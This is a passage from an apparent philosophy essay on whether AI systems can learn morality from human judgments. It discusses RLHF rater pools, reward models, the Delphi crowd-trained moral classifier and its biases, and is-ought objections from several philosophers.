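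Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and told them to select the clip "in which better things happen". A short guide explained what was better in each task, for example that a robot should move to the right or that a spaceship should shoot its enemies without getting shot. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues report no rate of agreement, but they assumed in their model that the contractors answered at random 10% of the time.

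Each of these games and robot tasks already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the program, so they could check whether the raters had conveyed the right goal. After 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari programs had mixed results, even with 5,500 comparisons. So comparisons can convey a goal quite well if the raters know what it is. Researchers can't run the same check on a chatbot's morality, because no one has a true moral score to compare it with.

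For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test on whether they could spot sensitive or harmful text and whether their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, most were under 35 and came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

The contractors' instructions put helpfulness to the user first while they were producing training data, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Even the evaluation instructions would not have told a rater what to do about the shopping story, because they defined a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead the *user*. The user here is the daughter, who knows that her mother is not out shopping. For difficult trade-offs, the instructions told contractors to use their best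 judgment and to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Bai and colleagues gave their raters less guidance. They told them that lying isn't helpful and that a good assistant resembles a friend or an expert, but mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They recruited mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where they accepted only workers in the United States. When they reviewed this workforce, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. They kept the workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, expecting that people who write well would also judge well. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful of its two answers.

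Contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In Bai and colleagues' project, researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Choosing between two answers by coin toss would produce 50% agreement. These rates differ from the 73–27 split in the example, where two raters picked at random would agree only about 60% of the time. Since so few prompts asked for a moral judgment, neither rate is much evidence of how far raters agree on moral questions.

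Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. They did not claim that this group was the right source of preferences.

### Later workforces and comparisons made by AI

These workforces date from 2022 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to who judges answers for the chatbots of 2025 and 2026. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick report in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that professional workforces were by then producing the data for the most popular language models, and that developers did not always document how they combined or adjusted different raters' judgments. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a textbook chapter (print edition 2026), that developers in practice use RLHF to improve performance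 on specific skills and do not measure how well a model fits particular values. Researchers are trying to represent the values of different populations with new datasets and with models that adapt to individual users.

An existing AI model can also supply the preferences in place of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as an alternative to RLHF. Developers had already used it successfully on language models by the time of that survey. The formulas stay the same, but the bridge premise changes from "most raters preferred A" to "another model preferred A". Anyone who concludes from this that the chatbot ought to give answer A must explain why that model's preferences deserve to be followed. The explanation may still depend on raters if people's comparisons shaped the judging model, or it may depend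 on written principles if developers gave the model some to apply.

### Assumptions inherited from utility theory

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the long history of the idea that a single number can represent how good an answer is. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised people to weigh both how good or bad an outcome would be and how probable it was. Bentham thought everything in life could be weighed this way, and in the twentieth century the philosopher Frank Ramsey expressed the idea mathematically. Like the Andersons' program JEREMY, a reward model produces a total, but the raters' choices determine what counts towards it.

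The most important result for RLHF is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about one person choosing between gambles. If the person's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A reward model's preferences are always transitive because it gives each answer one score. But most raters might prefer the invitation to talk over the shopping story, the shopping story over a refusal to help, and the refusal over the invitation to talk. No three scores can reproduce all of these preferences. If the majorities are the same size, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, and the model predicts that raters are indifferent between them.

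Reinforcement learning has a separate origin in control engineering, where the designer defines success, for example as using the least energy, so a higher reward means better performance by definition. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF applies the same methods to language, where no such definition exists. They list several assumptions that RLHF inherits from these traditions or adds in practice, including that all preferences can be measured, that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour, that choices between pairs are a suitable basis for representing human values, and that one model can represent many people.

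They also list reasons for doubt. Preferences change over time, and a rater may judge differently after hundreds of answers in a row, although the loss treats each comparison as independent. The screen layout can influence the choice. People also have preferences about their own preferences, as the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out. A rater might pick the shopping story because it is soothing and still wish that she cared more about candour, but her comparison would record only the pick. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers a single person, so it doesn't justify merging the choices of 40 contractors into one scale. Economists disagree about whether any method of merging them is sound.

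These doubts matter less when the reward model is used only to predict raters' choices. It can do that well on average even if some of the choices are inconsistent, as Bai and colleagues' checks showed. The doubts matter more when developers treat the prediction as a measure of how good an answer is and train a policy to maximise it. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues prefer "reward model" to "preference model", since the score is a training target and not an accurate picture of what people value. They also connect the problem to Hume, citing work in economics on whether theories that infer preferences from choices run into the gap between "is" and "ought". The word "values" can obscure this problem because it has several meanings. Kim and colleagues separated two of them, and Lambert points out a third from reinforcement learning, where a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward.

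### Comparison with ethicist-labelled cases

MedEthEx and GenEth also learned from choices between two actions, but they needed an ethicist to score what was at stake. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to note whether an answer gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. Two raters who chose the invitation to talk, one because it is honest and the other because it sounds warmer, would have contributed the same data.

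The missing reasons make errors harder to trace. At an early stage, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest unhappiness. These policies would probably have referred the daughter to a counsellor. Unlike GenEth's driving principle, they contained no faulty condition to look up, so the team had to work backwards from the behaviour. They concluded that asking raters to pick the more harmful answer was partly to blame, because it taught the model what to avoid but not how to reply well to a difficult message. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training and planned to have raters choose the best answer in future.

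| | Ethicist-labelled cases (MedEthEx, GenEth) | Raters' comparisons (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | One ethicist or a few | Dozens of paid raters, and sometimes another AI model |
| What the judge must say | Which action is right, which duties are involved and how strongly | Which answer is better, following instructions about helpfulness, honesty and harm |
| What the program learns | A principle stating when one action is preferable to another | A score for any answer, and then a policy that produces high-scoring answers |
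| Whether reasons survive | Partly: anyone can read the duty scores and the learned conditions | No: only the choice enters the reward model |
| Breadth | One type of dilemma at a time, with 18 possible combinations of scores in MedEthEx | Almost any request in writing, though few prompts ask for a moral judgment |
| How people correct an error | Add or relabel a case, then read the revised principle | Change the instructions or the mix of data, collect new comparisons, retrain, then test the behaviour |

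## The case that learning from judgments is moral learning

A reward model learns from people's choices without anyone giving it a moral principle. Some philosophers and computer scientists count this in its favour, because they think people learn morality in much the same way. On their view, a machine that learns from enough human judgments can come to recognise what matters morally in a situation, as a well-brought-up person does. The argument would then assume that such a machine's verdicts deserve trust for the same reason a sensible person's do.

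### How people learn morality

Parents tell a small child who snatches a toy to give it back, and they praise the child for sharing. They rarely state a principle, yet most children soon work out that snatching a toy is different from snatching scissors from a baby.

The philosopher Peter Railton explains moral learning as a use of ordinary learning. In a talk abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, he starts with foraging animals, which build a model of their surroundings and possible actions. The model predicts both what will happen and how good or bad it will be. Railton offers this as an alternative to asking which moral dispositions evolution would have built into people. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, he describes ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect and respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation. Someone could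 have that capacity without being able to state a single principle, so a neural network's lack of stated principles need not count against it.

Researchers already use some of the same mathematics for children and machines. *Moral Learning* (Cushman, Kumar and Railton, 2017) introduces psychological research that draws on reinforcement learning, among other methods, to explain how people acquire moral judgments. Railton treats the extension to machines as an open question. In one of the 2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics at Oxford, he asked whether the methods that had succeeded at games, image recognition and translation might also succeed at identifying moral issues.

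Aristotle held a much older version of this view. He thought a young person could not have practical wisdom, because it concerns particular situations and takes experience. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) infer from this that a machine cannot act morally until it has learned from realistic data. They propose that its moral reward should come from other people's reactions, reflection on its own past actions and watching moral exemplars.

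One weakness of the comparison with children is that children also learn from bad teachers. A child whose parents despise the neighbours will probably learn to despise them too, by the same process. Even a good upbringing may produce errors. Greene (2017), replying to Railton, suggests that some intuitions people experience as the voice of duty or virtue may only reflect the computational limits of learning through emotion. Railton's definition allows for this, because it requires the capacity to be *reliable* about features that really are relevant. But showing that a machine learned as people do would not show that it had found those features.

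### Why examples may succeed where rules fail

Kaas (2022), in *Implementing machine ethics*, argues that bottom-up reinforcement learning is the best way to make machines ethical, and describes the process as raising them. Principles stated in advance break down in situations nobody foresaw. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, give the example of a rule against killing, which would need exceptions for spiders in the house, self-defence and killing time. A programmer could keep adding exceptions and never finish.

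Principles also conflict, as they did over the daughter's request. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the similar example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings. Someone who judges a particular lie of this kind has to weigh honesty against kindness, so the verdict records the result even if the person could not explain the weighing. The judged case also keeps details a rule would leave out, such as whether the loved one will remember the lie.

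A program that learns from examples can still encounter situations unlike any in its training data. LaCroix and Luccioni call this the long-tail problem in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025). A system in the real world may face endlessly many situations, and the rare ones are hard to collect. A system making moral decisions can do serious harm in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program can only lose a game. Researchers therefore have to test whether learning from examples handles such situations better than following rules.

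### How Delphi learned from a crowd

Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues built, is such a test. It is a language model that predicts what Americans would think of an everyday act. It went online in October 2021 and eventually received more than four million queries from the public. A user types a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or a matter of individual discretion, with a short comment such as "it's rude".

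The team started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that some of them had helped develop to answer common-sense questions. They chose it because moral judgment often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, a person has to know about electric shocks to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

They then trained the model for about three days on 1.7 million moral judgments, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.5 million came from an existing collection of people's views on everyday situations. The rest came from short stories about moral and immoral actions, a set of unambiguous moral situations, and social media posts that crowdworkers had checked for prejudice.

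The team made many of Delphi's 1.7 million training items by rewriting others, so there were fewer separate human decisions than items. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to agree with the first and disagree with the second. They also combined actions with different circumstances and varied the grammar and punctuation. Even so, Delphi learned from far more material than MedEthEx, which had four cases.

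### How well Delphi predicts the crowd

Jiang and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged 92.8% of Delphi's answers plausible on a sample of 1,000 items it had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers judged each answer, and the majority view counted. This test is a little easier to pass than one that requires reproducing the original label, because people can find more than one answer plausible.

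OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with example items in its prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. The journal accepted the paper in December 2024, and these models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how Delphi compares with the chatbots of 2026.

Even at the time, the comparison with GPT-3 gave Delphi an advantage, because Delphi had trained on a huge number of items in the same format as the test. GPT-3 gained more than 22 percentage points from at most 30 examples, so much of its deficit probably came from unfamiliarity with the kind of answer the researchers wanted, not from a lack of moral sense. A version of Delphi trained on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, fewer than 2,000 items, reached 86.9%, which suggests that the model had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text and common-sense questions.

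The best evidence that a model can learn from examples how context affects a judgment comes from small changes in wording. Delphi judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. It judged throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this ability systematically. When they added a circumstance to a simple act, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount 74.5% of the time. A programmer would have had to write a great many exceptions to match this with rules.

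Delphi did less well at separating wrongdoing from bad taste. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 descriptions of behaviour that people in an earlier study had found odd but hardly immoral, such as a man covering his chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. Delphi classified 11 of them as wrong. Its makers had deliberately mixed manners with morals in the training data, citing psychologists who deny that any coherent line separates the two. But most people would distinguish putting ketchup on a salad from theft, and a learner with Railton's ethical sensitivity should too.

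### Whose judgments Delphi learned

The Delphi team also had a political reason for learning from a crowd. Designers who start from principles must use their own moral judgment to decide which principles to consider. Jiang and colleagues argue that starting from many people's views about simple, familiar situations leaves designers less to decide. They concede that they still made some value-laden choices, but regard keeping these to a minimum as a strong advantage.

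This is a good reason to prefer a crowd to three engineers. But designers who no longer choose the principles still choose whom to ask and which data to include. Delphi's crowdworkers were mostly educated, white and American, and its answers reflect this. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. The team included the social media posts partly to counteract prejudice, which is a moral aim, though an easy one to defend. According to Fraser and colleagues, the team also updated the online version to stop it giving racist and sexist verdicts after users published examples of its flaws.

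To measure the remaining prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people. This produced 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate was highest, about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements used "should have the right" instead of "have the right", Delphi rejected only 0.2%.

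Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between how the world is and how people think it should be. Someone might deny that people in North Korea have a certain right because the government does not respect it, while insisting that they should have it. If this is the explanation, Delphi learned people's ideals as well as their observations. That is more than its critics might expect from a record of opinions, though those ideals are still facts about what the crowd believes.

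The test also depends on a normative principle that did not come from the crowd. Jiang and colleagues assumed that every group should have every right in the Declaration, so they counted each answer that disagreed as a bias. If they had used only their crowdworkers' labels as the standard, some of the same answers might have counted as accurate predictions.

### Which moral theory Delphi's answers resemble

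Delphi might have learned a moral theory from its training data, even though the data did not name one. Fraser and colleagues looked for such a theory with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlook. They rephrased many of the items in several ways because Delphi's answers were sensitive to wording.

On a scale that measures agreement with the two halves of utilitarianism, Delphi's answers agreed with every statement implying that everyone's welfare matters equally, but with none that would justify harming someone for the greater good. For example, it classified torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, even if the bomb would kill hundreds. Many deontologists also reject this second half of utilitarianism.

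Delphi's judgments were not entirely consistent. In the trolley problem, a runaway streetcar will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Delphi approved of pulling the switch, but disapproved of pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar and of sacrificing one person in eight other dilemmas. Many people also accept pulling the switch but not pushing the man. Other inconsistencies were harder to excuse. For example, Delphi mostly agreed that an act cannot be wrong if it accords with scripture, but mostly disagreed when the justification was religious tradition.

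On the other questionnaires, Delphi's answers put personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Fraser and colleagues note that earlier studies associate this pattern with young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who probably supplied most of the labels. They cannot prove the link because they lacked data on the political views of Delphi's crowdworkers. They also tested an updated version of Delphi, so its makers' corrections may have affected the answers. But the explanation is plausible, and it weakens the claim that a broad sample makes a model neutral. Choosing labels by majority vote can erase a minority's view before training starts. Delphi's answer on abortion changed from "it's murder" in an early version to "it's acceptable" in a later one, and either answer would misrepresent the views of millions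 of Americans.

### Accuracy and moral correctness

A model can predict labels accurately even if the labels are wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni raise this objection to tests meant to measure how ethical an AI system is. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable accident. A car that scored well against these data would match the players' average choices, but concluding from this that it acted ethically would derive an "ought" from an "is". LaCroix and Luccioni do not discuss Delphi, but the same objection applies to its 92.8% score.

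LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that nobody can build a true test of ethics. Such a test would assume *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them, and philosophers disagree about that view. They consider the reply that a program could perhaps learn morality without moral facts, just as engineers can train one to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns do not exist. They answer that the pictures exist and people agree on what a unicorn looks like. The equivalent for morality would be a test of social conventions, which is possible but measures something other than ethics.

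Their argument still allows crowd labels to be evidence of what is right. A moral realist could hold that when nearly everyone condemns helping a friend spread fake news, their agreement is some reason to think it wrong. But this is a substantial claim about people's moral competence, and no test score can establish it.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is *descriptive*, meaning that it predicts what people judge and does not prescribe a moral truth. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing every judgment in it, and they say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how anyone should live. They also came to word their main result more carefully. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier version of the paper that first appeared in 2021, they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In the later paper, they say that its predictions match crowdworkers'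 labels.

This reply answers LaCroix and Luccioni completely, as long as Delphi only makes predictions. But its makers also had a language model propose sentences for a story and used Delphi to select the most morally positive ones. Readers found the resulting stories kinder and fairer than those from other methods, and no worse written. Some of Delphi's makers later joined other researchers in using it to steer programs away from harmful actions in text-based games. In both cases, researchers decided that a program should act on the crowd's predicted approval, and calling the prediction descriptive does not justify that decision. Fraser and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what a machine should do if 70% of annotators think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong, which is almost the same split as in the case of the daughter's chatbot.

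### From Delphi's verdicts to a reward model's scores

Delphi worked much like a reward model when it selected sentences for a story, but the two are trained on different kinds of judgments. Delphi's crowdworkers judged acts as good, bad or discretionary, so Delphi can classify an act as wrong, which a reward model cannot do because its scores are relative. Delphi's judgments are also about morality and manners, whereas a reward model's scores mix these with helpfulness, accuracy and style.

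A reward model usually has more context than Delphi did. Delphi usually judged an act from a phrase or a sentence, and "lying to my father" would leave out nearly everything that makes the daughter's case hard. A rater comparing two replies can read her whole message, including that her father grieves again each time he hears the truth. The argument that examples preserve what rules omit is therefore stronger for RLHF than for Delphi. A model trained with RLHF can also answer requests that nobody wrote a rule for, although the reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those that raters compared.

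RLHF only partly resembles human upbringing. Of Berberich and Diepold's three sources of moral reward, it clearly includes other people's reactions, which are the raters' choices. The answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT to imitate could serve as exemplars, if the contractors were good ones. The training has no stage for reflection, in which the model would assess whether its past answers could have been better. A parent also usually makes clear that hitting was what the child did wrong, whereas the reward model receives a rater's choice without the reason for it.

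The argument from a broad sample is the hardest to apply to reward models. Delphi's data came from a narrow part of American society, but InstructGPT's came from only about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI screened and instructed. A developer could recruit more widely and give fewer instructions, but would then depend even more on the raters' own moral judgment.

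## The objection that preference data cannot yield an "ought"

A developer who recruits more raters gets a better record of what people choose. Critics of learning from preferences argue that no such record, however large, can establish what a chatbot ought to do. For one comparison of the two replies to the daughter, the reasoning they object to is short:

1. A rater read both replies and chose the one that invites the father to talk about his wife.
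2. Therefore, the chatbot ought to give that reply.

Someone could accept the first statement and deny the second without contradicting herself, perhaps because she thinks the rater was careless. The argument becomes valid if we insert a bridge premise:

- The chatbot ought to give whichever reply the rater chose.

The premise is hard to believe when stated this plainly, and the later stages of RLHF don't supply a better one. Recruiting more raters and fitting a reward model only improve the prediction of what raters will choose. The developer introduces the "ought", usually without stating it, by deciding that the chatbot should act on that prediction.

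### Mimetic and anchored alignment

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, state the objection formally. They take their version of the is-ought gap from Singer's *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015), which holds that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion. For an argument with premises *p* and conclusion *c*, they write:

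N(*c*) ∧ G(*c*) → N(*p*)

N(*c*) means that the conclusion is normative, G(*c*) that the premises fully ground it, and N(*p*) that at least one premise is normative. So if no premise is normative, either the conclusion isn't normative or the premises don't fully ground it. Their example is "Few people tell the truth, therefore not telling the truth is ethical." They object only to the inference, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad.

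Kim and colleagues distinguish *mimetic* alignment, in which a machine imitates what people do, prefer or say they value, from *anchored* alignment, which ties the machine's behaviour to something valuable in itself, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be honest as often as the average person is, while an anchored machine would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

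Many systems combine data about what people do or prefer with normative premises. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Those pedestrians were polite, but on a crowded New York street the same method might have produced what they call a "demon wheelchair". They classify the system as a hybrid because its designers chose a setting in which people behaved well. By that standard, InstructGPT was also a hybrid, because OpenAI's instructions to its contractors had already supplied some normative premises.

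Other researchers have made the bridge premise explicit. One team built a program that used votes from the Moral Machine, the online game about driverless cars, to choose between possible victims. The program gave each option points according to how highly voters ranked it. As Kim and colleagues reconstruct the argument, people collectively gave the most points to saving the passenger instead of the pedestrian, the option with the most points is right, and therefore saving the passenger is right. The argument is valid, but Kim and colleagues doubt its second premise because a vote can go badly wrong. They cite Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 in the 1830s to deny Black men the right to vote.

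### Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values

Kim and colleagues accept that adding a general premise, such as "machines ought to have our values", would make the argument valid, but they think the premise is false because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another.

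These are good reasons not to copy people's conduct, but they count for less against raters' comparisons, because people often judge better than they behave. A rater chooses the better of two replies, and she might choose the candid one even if she tells her own father comforting lies. Raters can still approve of bad things.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim and colleagues add that the new premise, that machines ought to imitate us, only moves the problem, and they ask what facts could justify it. A justification from facts alone would face the same gap between "is" and "ought". But an advocate could instead give a moral argument, for example that a company has no special authority on moral questions and so should defer to the public. Any normative premise can be asked for a justification, including the principles of consistency and autonomy that Kim and colleagues prefer. They give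 brief reasons for those principles and refer readers elsewhere for the full defence.

Kim and colleagues also make a more specific charge of circularity. Deciding whether training data are biased or unethical takes moral principles. They argue that it would be "viciously circular" to get those principles from a learning system, and that ethicists' judgments are no substitute because they are biased too. The circularity charge is correct when a system's own output is the only check on its data. A reward model fitted to prejudiced comparisons would give high scores to prejudiced answers, and those scores would make the comparisons look unbiased.

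A developer can escape that circle by checking raters' choices against other people's judgments, against principles and against what happened to the users, then revising whatever seems least credible. Scientists check instruments against one another in the same way, although none of them is perfect. The principles can draw on human judgment, as long as they are independent of the data they are used to test. Kim and colleagues set a stricter requirement, but they concede that bottom-up learning avoids the fallacy if ethical principles validate the norms it produces.

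### What a record of choices leaves out

Other critics ask whether the data contain enough information to learn morality from, even if everyone in them behaves well. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of RLHF in which a program watches how others behave and infers what reward they are pursuing. They first consider bad behaviour, using a simulated shop where an agent can buy a trinket worth $60 to it for $30, or walk out without paying and risk a penalty of 100 points. Stealing pays better than buying if the chance of getting caught is below about 30%, so a program that inferred its values from such agents would learn to steal.

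Good behaviour is also a poor guide without the reasons for it. When a patient is in pain, one carer might call a nurse while another holds his hand. Both are following the norm of attending to someone in pain, but a program that records only their behaviour registers two different actions. Arnold and colleagues list four things people use to judge an action that a simple model of behaviour omits: the agent's intention, the reasons for the action, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

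They also prove that some norms are impossible to capture with a simple reward function. Their example is abstract, but a robot in a care home could face the same problem. Suppose that after the kitchen it must go to the hall and then the garden, and after the garden to the hall and then back to the kitchen. The right move from the hall depends on where the robot was before. If the reward depends only on the robot's current room, its action and the next room, then a policy that always makes the same move from the hall will earn as much as any other. That policy breaks one of the norms on half of its visits. The designers could fix this by including the robot's history in its current state, but they would have to decide which parts of the history matter morally.

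RLHF largely avoids this technical problem, because a reward model scores an answer in light of the whole conversation. If the daughter mentioned earlier that her father had once made her promise never to lie to him, both the raters and the reward model could take that into account. A comparison also records the alternative the rater rejected, which a program usually can't get from observing ordinary behaviour. But it still doesn't record the rater's reason for the choice.

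Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain why that omission matters. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but you stop to save a drowning child. You did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an apology, because the promise was a real reason even though a stronger one outweighed it. A reward is a single number, so it can't represent two different kinds of reason. The score for the shopping story might combine the grief it spares the father, the deception and the warmth of the writing, and nobody could recover these from the total. If someone asked a chatbot why it told the story, it could truthfully answer only that doing so maximised the reward, which Knoks and Slavkovik consider no real justification.

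Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a system needs a separate reward function for morality before anyone can properly call its behaviour moral. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, where avoiding them was meant to stand for ethical behaviour. The rewards it learned from demonstrations mixed the aims of the game with the penalty for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that moral terms apply to it. A reward model that mixes morality with helpfulness and style fails the same test. They prefer systems with a separate reward for each value. However, the one they examine ranks the values in a fixed order, and a promise might outweigh someone's welfare in one situation but not in another.

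Knoks and Slavkovik describe the form a moral reward should take but leave open what would give it authority, so this is not an is-ought argument. A developer could meet all of these conditions and still fill the moral reward function with bad values.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, combines the problem of missing reasons with Hume's is-ought gap. A rater who picks one answer over another might be expressing a deep moral commitment, a passing whim or a wish to conform. She might also have misunderstood the options or be trying to influence the AI's future answers. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and Spizzirri claims that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity.

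That claim treats two problems as one. A developer can learn more about a rater's motives by asking her again a week later, letting her answer in private or testing whether she understood the replies. These checks might establish that she was acting on a moral commitment, but they can't establish that the commitment is correct. Hume's problem is only the second of these.

Some researchers respond by assuming that each person has a *utility function*, a consistent scale of how good every outcome is, and using data only to estimate it. Spizzirri replies that this puts the missing "ought" into the assumption. He is right, but a premise that bridges facts about preferences and moral conclusions is supposed to contain an "ought". The mistake is to present the assumption as a technical convenience and not defend it.

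He argues that developers fall into the trap whenever they freeze a set of values and optimise a system towards it. Retraining on recent preferences doesn't help, he says, because it produces only "a fresher dead snapshot". He would prefer systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but admits nobody knows whether this is achievable. Even if it is, the interactions will only provide more facts about what people do, and someone will still have to decide which of those facts should shape the system's values.

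### Who makes the choices and who answers for them

Luca Rivelli also discusses this need for human choice in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle*, a paper in the proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). He argues that training on books about ethics doesn't close Hume's gap, even though the books are full of "oughts". In his view, the machine learns "lying is wrong" as a fact about which words appear in a text. The books also contradict one another, so people must choose which to include or favour.

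His second argument comes from the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning. No learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem, so success on a particular problem depends on assumptions that people build in. Some of those assumptions have moral consequences. For example, a hospital might use a program that estimates each patient's probability of being at high risk, and flag only those who score at least 0.80. The high threshold saves money by avoiding false alarms, but the hospital will miss more patients whose symptoms are subtle. Similarly, the penalty weight in RLHF is an engineering setting that affects how a minority's views are treated.

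Rivelli adds a third argument, that even a correct principle needs people to apply it to real situations, though he considers this the weakest of the three. He concludes that people must make moral choices at some point in designing, training or using the system. This is true, but it doesn't count against RLHF, whose developers choose the raters, the instructions and the penalty. It refutes only the idea that a machine could discover ethics from data with no moral input, and Rivelli acknowledges that few people have tried to build one.

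In *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, Boyles (2024) draws on work by Seth Baum to identify three choices that the data can't settle: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. OpenAI had to make all three choices for InstructGPT, and the contractors' rankings could not have shown that it chose rightly.

Boyles concludes that a bottom-up machine's apparent moral judgments lack a proper basis. But he has made the same complaint about top-down machines, and it seems to apply to people too, since children also learn morality from what they see and hear. If children's judgments can still be well founded, learning from facts does not by itself make a machine's judgments unfounded. A critic would have to identify something that children gain and machines do not, such as the ability to understand reasons.

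In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) focus more on what happens after the verdict. They reject the claim that Delphi is merely descriptive, because a program that calls an act wrong is making a normative statement whatever its makers intended. This argument goes slightly too far, since a pollster can report that people condemn something without condemning it herself. It applies better to a chatbot trained with RLHF, which either writes the shopping story or refuses, rather than reporting what raters would say about it.

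They also deny that averaging moral judgments brings anyone closer to the truth. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close, but anyone could check the ox's actual weight. Majorities in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and averaging their views would preserve the prejudice. Moral opinion about slavery and homosexuality changed because dissenters argued with the majority. Talat and colleagues call the method "populism without democracy" because nobody can change a trained model's verdicts by arguing with it.

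Their argument about responsibility applies directly to RLHF. A crowdworker can answer for her judgment about the case in front of her, but a model that combines thousands of such judgments can respond to a new case with a verdict that no individual holds. If the chatbot gives the daughter the shopping story and her father realises that she lied, the crowdworkers can say that they never saw her message, and the engineers that they never considered the question. The company could still accept responsibility, as manufacturers do, but the daughter might find nobody who could explain the decision.

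Accountability is different from correctness, because a judge who explains herself and hears appeals can still be wrong. The chatbot's lack of accountability gives people a reason not to accept its verdicts, even if many of them are right.

### How much the gap proves

Hume's gap concerns logical entailment, and scientific theories aren't entailed by their data either. No number of observed falls entails the law of gravity, but physicists accept it because it explains those observations and predicts new ones. So the fact that human judgments don't entail a moral conclusion isn't enough to show that we can't learn morality from them.

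The comparison with science only partly helps advocates of learning from raters. Observations of falling objects support a theory about falling objects, but raters' choices directly support only a theory about raters. To draw moral conclusions from those choices, an advocate must assume that they indicate what is right, as an astronomer assumes that a telescope's image shows what is in the sky. The astronomer can test the telescope by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to look, but nobody can check raters' moral judgments without relying on other moral judgments. An advocate still needs a bridge premise, even if it makes the conclusion probable rather than certain.

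Philosophers also disagree about whether the gap exists. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior showed that the simplest version of it, that no normative conclusion follows from non-normative premises, is false. "Most raters chose the invitation to talk" entails that either most raters chose the invitation or the chatbot ought to insult the father, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is true. If that conclusion counts as normative, an "ought" has followed from an "is". If it doesn't, we can combine it with another descriptive statement, that most raters did not choose the invitation, and the two together entail that the chatbot ought to insult the father.

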